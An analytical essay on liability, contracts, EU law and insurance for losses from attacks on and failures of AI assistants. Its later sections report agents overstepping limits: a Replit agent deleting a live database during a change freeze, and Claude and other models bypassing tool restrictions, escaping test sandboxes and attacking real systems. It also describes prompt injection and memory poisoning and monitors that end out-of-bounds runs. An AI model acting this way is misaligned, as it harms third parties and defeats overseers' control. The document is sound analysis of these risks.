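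Meta said the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". The company blamed a bug in separate code that should have checked whether the new email address belonged to the account. Torres and colleagues instead cite the incidents as evidence that language models are easy to manipulate with false information.

Meta's explanation is plausible, but this was still a failure of an AI product. The assistant could start a password reset, and strangers could get it to do so by asking. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, this time without hidden text. An ordinary check in the code would have stopped the attack, however easily the model could be manipulated.

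Meta was both vendor and deployer, so it could not pass the cost of repairs to another company. It switched the assistant off, removed the code that let the assistant reset accounts, and began checking its other chatbots. But the account owners lost their accounts and privacy. Many of them may never have used the assistant, which would make them third parties to it even though they were Meta's customers. Whittaker does not mention any compensation for them.

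If Whittaker is right about two-factor authentication, the owners could have protected themselves by turning it on. They still weren't the least cost avoiders, because Meta could have protected everyone with one check, while each owner would have had to guard against a flaw they had no way of knowing about.

### Banks and their customers' agents

Banks have begun to tell customers that they may have to pay for what their AI agents do. Some agents access accounts through services that customers give their bank login to, known as credential-sharing services. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase executives said that the bank blocks some of these services and that customers could be liable if an agent using their login did something they didn't want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*.

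Other outlets reported the warning in firmer terms. The French site ActuIA wrote in *Agents IA* (2026) that customers would bear the losses. The Chinese site 凤凰网 reported in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026) that JPMorgan chief executive Jamie Dimon said customers who authorise an agent must answer for that decision. None of these accounts describes a customer who lost money and was refused a refund, so "could face liability" is the safest reading. JPMorgan's view of who should bear future losses is weaker evidence than a record of who paid for past ones.

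Other banks soon adopted the same position. Citi changed its online user agreement to make customers responsible for agents acting on their behalf (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). Wells Fargo followed within days (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026), and Bank of America had done the same by the end of November (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026).

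A bank that neither sold nor chose the agent is a third party, like Mr Okafor when Dana's assistant leaks his contract. But the bank has a contract with the customer who chose the agent, and can rewrite that contract to protect itself. The banks' terms are also harsher on customers than the rule in *Delegation Rights*, which would make the agent's provider liable for actions outside the authorised scope. Under the banks' terms, the customer would have to recover the money from the provider.

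The banks have a good security argument for restricting AI agents. A bank can't easily tell a customer from software using the customer's password, or check whether the software is following its instructions. The banks also have a commercial motive, which Albu (2026) explains in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. An agent could move idle cash from a checking account, which pays 0.1 percent on average, to an account paying 3.3 percent or more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 percent on those deposits would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Wells Fargo's chief executive called such fears completely exaggerated, according to 凤凰网.

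Evidence of actual harm is weaker. Axios reported in October that major banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents seemed to have exceeded their instructions, which doesn't necessarily mean they were attacked. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. EconoTimes, which relays both reports, gives no figure for money lost.

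Some companies avoid the question of who pays by limiting what an agent can do:

- Citi lets customers give certain outside services read-only access to their account data.
- The brokerage Charles Schwab plans a connection through MCP that would show balances and research but not allow transfers.
- Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets assistants place trades once the user approves them, but not make payments or withdrawals, according to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*.

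Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is keeping its limits on agents while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on access, Albu reports, but they may be less happy about the warnings. By early December they were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair (PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026)). Financial services lawyers say the growing use of agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

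### What vendors' contracts pass on

Vendors' contracts with business customers can shift costs in three ways. In a disclaimer, the vendor states what it doesn't promise, such as accurate output. A cap limits how much the vendor will pay. An indemnity requires one side to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

The newsletter Secure Agentics finds disclaimers and an indemnity in Anthropic's commercial terms, and similar provisions in OpenAI's. The major providers also warn customers that a model might be coerced. The newsletter's author recently met a chief executive who assumed, wrongly in the author's view, that he could hold the provider responsible if a model went rogue. Private subscribers sign different terms from businesses.

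An indemnity can hide who really pays. Suppose the leak of Mr Okafor's contract costs him $60,000 in lost profit, Dana's firm spends $8,000 on lawyers, and the vendor spends $2,000 on an investigation, for a total of $70,000. The table shows what each of them ends up paying. All the figures are made up.

| What happens next | Vendor | Dana's firm | Mr Okafor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody compensates him | $2,000 | $8,000 | $60,000 |
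| He wins $40,000 from the vendor | $42,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| The vendor then recovers the $40,000 from Dana's firm | $2,000 | $48,000 | $20,000 |

In the last row, the vendor bears only 3 percent of the cost, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that it had lost a $40,000 case. With the earlier numbers for testing time, a vendor with a share that low wouldn't test at all. Whether an indemnity would cover this claim depends on how the indemnity is worded and on the courts.

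A liability cap normally binds only the people who signed the contract. If the vendor's liability to Dana's firm were capped at a year's fees of $600, Dana could recover no more than that towards her $8,000. Mr Okafor never agreed to the cap, so it wouldn't limit his claim.

Dana's firm might owe Mr Okafor money even without the indemnity. Torres and colleagues describe a poisoned memory that makes an assistant copy an outsider into emails about a confidential project, which puts the user in breach of a nondisclosure agreement. If Dana had signed such an agreement with Mr Okafor, he could claim against her firm for breaking it.

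Deployers also answer to regulators. According to Secure Agentics, a company that connects an agent to its customer records is usually the "controller" of that data under UK data protection rules. If a prompt injection made the agent email someone's medical history to a stranger, the deployer would have to report the breach and could do little to shift the blame to the vendor.

The newsletter illustrates the point with an accident. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated test databases from live ones more strictly. The author thinks that if the customer had been a British financial firm and the records personal data, the regulator would have pursued the customer and not Replit. The case doesn't count as an attack because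 no attacker was involved, but it shows how a loss might fall on a deployer.

### What the record leaves out

Nobody has a reliable total for these losses, and the known cases are a poor sample of the rest because some attacks are easier for victims to notice than others. An Instagram user who can't log in knows that something is wrong, while Mr Okafor might think he had simply lost a bid.

Even for the Meta case, there is a count of the people affected but no figure for the money lost. The count became public through a breach notice, in which Meta also said it didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed. A payment to a false bank account stored in an assistant's memory would probably be recorded as ordinary invoice fraud, if anyone reported it.

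A count of losses can also include attacks that don't belong in it. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source AI agents allegedly helped to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. The losses may be real, but the attackers used AI as a tool and didn't get in through the victims' own AI features, so the campaign isn't evidence of who pays when those features fail.

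Test results alone aren't enough to estimate losses from attacks. Expected losses are roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average harm from each success. If 1 percent succeed and each success costs $20,000, a thousand attempts a year would cause $200,000 in losses, and a million would cause $200 million. Researchers have measured success rates in great detail, but the other two numbers are mostly guesses.

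Better data would start with incident records that separate attacks from accidents and name the feature involved. Each record would list every party's loss before compensation, then every refund, settlement and indemnity payment, because an indemnity payment can change who ultimately bears the loss. Banks could publish how many disputed transactions involved an agent and how many of those they refunded, which would show whether JPMorgan's warning had become a practice.

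Vendors could publish how many security reports they receive, how many they rule out of scope, and what they pay in bounties. They could also say how many users had the affected feature switched on, so others could work out a rate. Losses like Mr Okafor's would still be the hardest to record, because people in his position don't know an assistant leaked their data until someone tells them.

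## What liability law and insurance put on vendors

Vendors can use contracts to pass losses on to customers, but only within legal limits. By 9 December 2026, every EU member state must have rules in force that make software makers pay for some harms even if they were careful, whatever their contracts say. American law is less settled. Insurers, who would pay many of the claims, have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

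### Software as a product

The EU's new rules are in Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. Under Article 4(1), software is a product. According to the preamble, this includes AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. A free assistant is also covered if a company supplies it in the course of business.

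Liability is strict, so under Article 10(1) injured people must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Article 8(1) lets them claim from the product's manufacturer and from the maker of a defective component. If a Dublin start-up sells an office assistant built on an American vendor's model, the start-up is a manufacturer, and the vendor is probably liable too, as the maker of a component. If both are liable, Article 12(1) makes each liable for the full compensation.

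Article 15 bars any contract term that limits what the injured person can claim. It applies only "in relation to the injured person", so a vendor could still ask a deployer to reimburse it under an indemnity.

Article 7 treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings don't make an unsafe product safe. Courts must consider any ability the product has to acquire new features after release, the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, and security requirements that bear on safety. They could therefore judge an assistant together with the mailbox and tools that people normally connect to it.

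A security vulnerability can itself be a defect, but under Article 7(3) a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The wide gap between models in PromptArmor's test therefore wouldn't prove that the most easily hijacked ones were defective.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) of the directive removes this defence when the defect is due to software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Article 4(5) counts the ability to supply updates as control, so the vendor of a hosted model has control for as long as the service runs. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a vendor that leaves a known vulnerability unfixed may have to pay for the resulting damage.

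The rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A substantial modification can bring an older assistant under them by making it a new product on the day of the change. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a substantial modification under Article 4(18) must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and must also create or increase a hazard. Adding memory to an assistant from 2025 could qualify, unless the vendor had planned for memory in that assessment.

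Some countries will miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that with five days left, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. People harmed there may have to rely on older law until the new law is in place.

### Proof and defences

Dana can't inspect the vendor's model or its test records. Under Article 9, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

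Article 10 then makes proof easier through presumptions, all of which the vendor can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence. It does the same if the product malfunctioned obviously or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
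- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble mentions AI here, and says that claimants needn't explain how the system works.

Under Article 13(1), a vendor remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party contributed to the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. Under Article 13(2), a court can reduce the award if the victim was at fault, for instance by failing to install an update.

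Under Article 11(1)(e), a vendor isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the vendor knew. Since researchers described indirect prompt injection in 2023 and showed memory poisoning in ChatGPT in 2024, a vendor would struggle to argue that either was undiscoverable. The defence doesn't cover a discoverable defect just because nobody knows how to fix it. Article 18 lets member states withhold the defence in some circumstances.

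A vendor would probably do better to argue that its product wasn't defective, because the public can't expect complete resistance to an attack that no company can fully stop. That argument is weaker if the vendor didn't use an available, affordable safeguard.

### One poisoned memory, three losses

Suppose Dana's firm is in Ireland, and she uses one assistant, which its vendor released in January 2027, at home and at work. A supplier's document plants a hostile entry in the assistant's memory. Over the next month, the assistant deletes her family photos, which a specialist recovers for €1,200. It also sends €4,000 from her personal account to a thief and emails the firm's price list to a competitor, which costs the firm €30,000 in lost work. The figures are made up.

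| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's photos, €1,200 | Yes, if she proves her case | Article 6(1)(c) covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
| Payment to the thief, €4,000 | No | Purely financial losses are outside the list of damage in Article 6 |
| The firm's leaked price list, €30,000 | No | Article 5(1) compensates only natural persons, and a leak doesn't destroy data |

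The directive therefore covers €1,200 of the €35,200, or about 3 percent, which is too small a share to justify any testing in the earlier model. ActuIA also interprets the directive as excluding financial losses.

Even Dana's claim for the photos could fail. If she had a free backup, she would have no material loss. If she used the deleted photos both privately and for work, the directive would not cover them, because it excludes data with any professional use. It covers physical property more broadly, excluding only property used exclusively for work. If the assistant turned off the heating and the pipes burst in a house that doubled as her office, the directive would cover the damage.

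Personal injury is covered as well. A poisoned memory that altered someone's medical history, as in Radware's demonstration, could lead to a much larger claim than lost photos would.

Other laws may cover the remaining losses. If the leaked files included Mr Okafor's personal data, he could seek compensation under EU data protection law, which the directive does not affect. Dana and her firm could sue for breach of contract or for fault under national law, but the directive's presumptions and its ban on liability limits would not apply.

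### The duty to report attacks

Victims can bring a claim only if they know about the attack, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may make more attacks known. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of "products with digital elements" have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

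An exploited vulnerability is one that a malicious actor has used in someone's system without permission, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. A flaw that the manufacturer patches before anyone exploits it doesn't count. EchoLeak probably wouldn't have triggered the reporting duty, since Microsoft said no attacker had obtained customers' data. The duty begins when the manufacturer learns of the problem, even from a complaint or a news story, and continues after support for the product ends, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains.

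It is less clear whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers hosted models. Article 3(1) covers "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions". Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance distinguishes software products from services provided only remotely. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), written before that guidance was final, says that purely cloud-based applications might be exempt. Remote processing that a product needs for its core functions would still be covered.

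On that reading, a desktop app or a browser extension such as Claude for Chrome is probably covered, along with the hosted model it can't work without. The same model might not be covered if people could reach it only through a website. The large vendors offer both apps and websites, so they would probably have to report an exploited flaw that affected their apps. The liability directive doesn't have this problem because it covers software however the vendor supplies it.

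For now, manufacturers have to report such flaws, but the Act's full security requirements don't apply until December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). After that, if a vendor breached them, a court could presume in a liability case that its product was defective.

### The dispute over the withdrawn directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and link a company's fault to what its system did. Companies as well as individuals could have used it, and it wasn't limited to physical damage and lost data, so it might have helped with the payment to the thief and the leaked price list. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

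On 22 October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability rules in the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and people hold its maker liable. She wants a new law that also covers harm during testing and development.

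Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, also thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, is among the members who see gaps in the law, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir.

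The AI Act works through supervision and fines, and a fine wouldn't repay Dana's €4,000, though Kokalari is right that adding rules to unfinished ones could confuse companies. Product liability already covers a charger that explodes, and from December it also covers software that injures someone, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. The gap is mainly in financial losses, leaks and harm to businesses, which a charger rarely causes.

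### The position in the United States

An American in Dana's position would rely mostly on state law. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused her loss. The outcome could depend on the vendor's test records. A company that saw an attack succeed in testing and released the feature without an available safeguard would have a weaker defense than one that tested thoroughly and found nothing.

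American courts developed strict product liability for physical goods and haven't settled whether it applies to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This is an early trial court ruling that other courts don't have to follow, but it would still help Dana, because following instructions in a stranger's document looks more like a design problem than an expression of ideas.

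Financial losses are hard to recover in America too. Many states restrict negligence and product claims for purely economic harm, which could defeat claims for the stolen money and the leaked price list. The firm could sue under its contract with the vendor, but courts usually enforce disclaimers and liability caps between businesses. Mr Okafor isn't bound by that contract, but he would still face the state limits on claims for economic harm.

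State laws on frontier AI do little for such people. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it.

The proposals in Congress mentioned earlier would affect liability differently. Hawley and Durbin's bill would settle the software question, Trahan's draft would make carelessness irrelevant to liability, and Lummis's bill would protect some developers. Without a new statute, much will depend on what judges in each state consider reasonable care.

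### How an insurer could price a feature

A liable company can insure itself, and an insurer has its own reasons to care which features the company switches on. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose this formula for the price of cover:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss: the cost of an incident, its probability per unit of use, and the amount of use. The next two adjust for the agent's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation factor allows for one cause producing many claims at once.

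Suppose Dana's assistant does 5,000 tasks a year, one task in 500,000 goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200 a year. The insurer sets the system factor at 1.5 because the assistant reads outside email and can send files. It sets the sector factor at 1, the accumulation factor at 1.2 and the profit margin at 10 percent. The premium is 200 × 1.5 × 1 × 1.2 / 0.9, or $400.

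Now a vendor offers a version with data-tracking rules that stop confidential files from going to untrusted addresses. If the insurer halves the system factor to 0.75, the premium falls to $200. The firm should be willing to pay up to $200 a year more for the safer version, even if Dana can't judge its security herself. The discount would ease the used-car problem, in which buyers won't pay for quality they can't see.

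Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less to cover systems whose defences give a firm guarantee than systems that rely on filters a creative attacker can get past. Insurers already give similar discounts of up to about 40 percent to nuclear plants and 25 percent to companies with excellent computer security. An underwriter would also ask how much an AI agent can do without approval, which tools it uses, and who manages it.

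Insurers have the most trouble estimating the probability of a loss, because they have few past losses to work from and those become outdated as models change. Trout and colleagues suggest using tests of ordinary performance to estimate how often an agent fails, and adversarial testing to estimate how bad a failure could be. Neither kind of test measures how many criminals will try to misuse the agent. They concede that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse, partly because insurance can encourage crime.

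Insurers may also face many claims at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold more than 80 percent of the market for models that businesses use through an API, so one successful attack could affect thousands of policyholders. An insurer can't spread that risk simply by selling more policies.

### When insurance leads to more prevention

Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. The vendor in the earlier example could prevent $2 million in losses with a $500,000 filter. If the vendor is liable but fully insured at a fixed premium, the filter saves it nothing. It would buy the filter if the insurer would cut its premium by $2 million for doing so.

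*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which effect is stronger. Insurance improves prevention most when the company would otherwise have too little reason to be careful and the insurer can see what precautions it takes. It can do more about harm to outsiders than harm to customers, because customers can already punish a careless company by leaving. Insurance is therefore more useful for preventing a leak of Mr Okafor's contract than for preventing an assistant from annoying its own users. Trout expects the largest gains for rare catastrophes, where markets discipline companies least and managers are most likely to be overconfident.

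Liability is a weaker deterrent for companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. A start-up with $5 million in assets that could cause $100 million in harm risks only the $5 million. An insurer covering the full $100 million would charge for all of the expected harm, which would give the start-up a reason to reduce it. The start-up wouldn't buy that much cover voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. Trout thinks the largest technology companies could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, so this argument applies mainly to smaller developers.

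Insurance can make policyholders less careful, a problem known as moral hazard, if insurers underprice policies to gain customers or can't observe how much care policyholders take. Some insurers have even encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Liability insurance also gives a vendor no reason to prevent losses it isn't liable for. In Dana's case, under the EU directive, those would be all the losses except the photos.

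Evidence from cyber insurance is encouraging but weak. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years at insured companies, compared with 250 percent across the economy. Companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and many scholars doubt that cyber insurers improve security much. Trout, who also wrote the 2025 article, works for an AI insurer and would benefit from wider use of AI insurance.

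### What insurers now exclude

In March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent" cover, general policies that don't mention AI but may have to pay for its failures. Insurers are now moving to exclude AI from these policies. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered wording that removes generative AI from general liability cover. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and that regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms so far.

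The standard wording applies to any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, so it would probably include Dana's assistant. Some insurers sell separate AI policies with limits up to $50 million, but these are expensive and often narrow. Trout and colleagues also recommend excluding failures of the underlying model, because these could affect many policyholders at once. If insurers do this, a deployer that has agreed to cover its vendor's liability could face a large uninsured claim.

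Frontier developers are insured for professional errors, general liability and cyber incidents. In 2025 Trout expected these policies to cover most of the small losses seen so far, but almost certainly not war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or failures of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against such catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Joint ownership would give each developer an interest in the others' precautions.

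Policies also limit the payment for each claim, so the total payout depends on whether the insurer counts an attack as one claim or many. If a vendor's policy pays up to $5 million per claim and one poisoned web page hijacks a thousand assistants, the insurer might owe up to $5 million in total or up to $5 million for each victim, subject to the policy's overall limit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Insurers have not yet settled what would make a thousand hijacked assistants a single event under AI policies.

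## What testing before release finds, and what would bring more of it

Courts and insurers will want to know how thoroughly a vendor tested its own product against attacks before selling it. Most public information about this testing comes from system cards.

### What system cards report

Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 described a wide range of pre-release tests, including safety tests for computer use and coding. The 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives more detail about the attackers, including how many attempts they made. That count can mislead, because the stronger version of the Shade attacker succeeded about 34 times as often against Opus 5 as the first version did with the same number of attempts. A buyer would learn more from how long the attacker was trained and on what.

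Vendors also test for harm that models cause without an attacker. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for destructive actions during coding. When testers supplied the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than two in a million outputs. At a rate of two in a million, testers would need about 1.5 million runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

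A result of zero is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. In the browser test with safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, so the true rate for those same attacks could have been as high as 0.27 percent. At that rate, sending one email to each of the 100,000 small firms imagined earlier would hijack about 270 assistants. The real upper limit is higher, because ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent.

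The prompt injection results in the Fable 5.1 card cover coding, browsing, desktop control and connected tools such as a mailbox. Most of the recent figures on poisoned memories and nearly full context windows come from outsiders who tested models already on sale. Vendors may run such tests privately, but Dana can't use unpublished results to choose an assistant.

### Features that arrive between models

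Anthropic issues a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Products change more often. In August, for example, an ordinary product update let incoming Gmail messages start tasks in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. OpenAI may well have tested the feature against attacks before releasing it, but a customer can't find that out from a model card that is older than the feature.

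Testing only the new features isn't enough either. When Dana's firm connected its chat channel and let the assistant run code, it added eight paths from a source to an action. A tester who checks only whether a chat message can trigger code covers one of the eight. Each of the other seven combines a new source or action with one that has already passed its tests. ZombieAgent exploited this kind of gap between ChatGPT's memory and its connectors.

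### The arithmetic of testers and attackers

Anderson used a thought experiment to show why even a very well-funded tester can lose. A product has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker, Paddy, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who defends the product, finds 100,000 in the same year. That is a tenth of the total, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10 percent.

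If each bug turns up at random, the chance that a tester has found a particular one after *h* hours is:

1 − e^(−h/m)

Here *m* is the average time needed to find that bug, a billion hours. The paper gives Brian 10 million hours a year, which by this formula would find him about 10,000 bugs and give him a 1 percent chance of knowing Paddy's. Anderson's figures for both are ten times too high and would require 100 million hours, so the defender is worse off than Anderson thought.

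Even at 100 million hours of testing a year, Brian finds only 63 percent of the bugs in ten years. By then Paddy has found ten, and the chance that Brian knows all ten is about 1 percent. Anderson added that Microsoft would have stopped reading Brian's reports long before then.

He listed three ways a defender might escape:

- Perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs affect security. Paddy then needs 100 helpers to find one a year, which is still far less work than Brian's.
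- One fix may remove many bugs. If half of the dangerous ones are of the same type, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) might eliminate them all.
- The part of the system that security depends on may be small enough for testers to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that vendors racing for market share would build it this way.

AI products have versions of all three. An assistant with fewer permissions can fail in fewer dangerous ways. Blocking images that carry data to a stranger's server stops every injection that uses that route, however the attacker words it. A rule in ordinary code about where contracts may be sent is short enough for a person to check, unlike a model's weights.

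### When both sides get AI testers

Automation lets everyone do more testing. Suppose AI multiplies both Paddy's and Brian's testing by the same factor, *k*, and Brian fixes whatever he finds. With Anderson's figures as the baseline, Paddy finds *k* bugs a year, and Brian has missed k·e^(−k/10) of them.

| Speed-up | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian missed |
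|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 95% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

AI testing at first helps Paddy, the attacker, who gets four times as many usable bugs when testing is ten times faster. With larger speed-ups, Brian, the defender, starts to run out of bugs to find, and when testing is 100 times faster Paddy has almost nothing left. Faster testing could therefore reverse Anderson's conclusion, at least for ordinary software with a fixed number of bugs, provided that Brian keeps his huge lead in testing hours and can write fixes as fast as he finds bugs.

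Prompt injection doesn't fit these assumptions well. Attackers can always reword an instruction, so they never run out of attacks, and new features give them more. AI testing should therefore improve the code around the model, such as the click handler in Claude for Chrome, more than it improves the model's judgement of what it reads.

### Tests that reached real websites

Realistic tests can harm people who have nothing to do with them. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed four kinds of unintended action by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Claude had:

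- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

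Anthropic presents these as the model's own behaviour, not as attacks by outsiders. But if a model will get around a tool's limits without anyone asking, an attacker's planted instruction could presumably get it to do the same.

Models including Claude Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July and discovered a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that followed. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and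 the search found no other case as serious.

Other testers had similar trouble. OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown vulnerability. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Meta then became the third major lab to report that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models live internet access by default.

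### Realism against harm to outsiders

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why cybersecurity tests are especially risky. Testers switch off the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do, set tasks that reward it for persistently getting around obstacles, and run those tasks many thousands of times. At the rate in the British exercise, about 200 of every thousand runs would affect outsiders. Testing meant to reduce an externality can therefore create one, since the owner of a server that the model probes is a third party to the test.

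A sealed copy of the internet protects outsiders but makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it wouldn't do to a real company. In the four incidents with the testing partner, Claude was told in the set-up that it was in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic's early view was that the models may have explained away evidence to the contrary. But that can't fully explain the incidents, because Anthropic reports that when it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

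Since August Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

- Tests run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. Testers check this before every evaluation, and first have the model try to escape under close supervision.
- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a way around it.
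- The prompt states limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and doesn't claim that there is no internet.
- A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area.

If a test needs live access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Before the incidents, the company mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after evaluations had ended, too late to prevent harm.

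For the attacks on Dana's assistant, the conflict is much milder. Testers can build a mock office with an invented Mr Okafor, plant a hostile email, and see where the assistant sends the contract, without involving a real client. Web browsing is harder to imitate, since much of the danger comes from the variety of real pages. Testers could save copies of those pages, or let the model read live ones while blocking forms and logins. Reading live pages still carries some risk, because the model can leak data by including it in a web address it requests.

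### What one vendor can do alone

A vendor could publish attack results for each feature and update them whenever it adds one. To make the results useful, it would have to identify the attacker and report the number of attempts, whether the attacker had practised on that model, and which safeguards were on. Buyers could then distinguish assistants that are secure from those that are only advertised well. However, a vendor might look worse than its competitors if it were the only one to publish honest numbers, and if there were a single benchmark, all vendors would be tempted to train for it.

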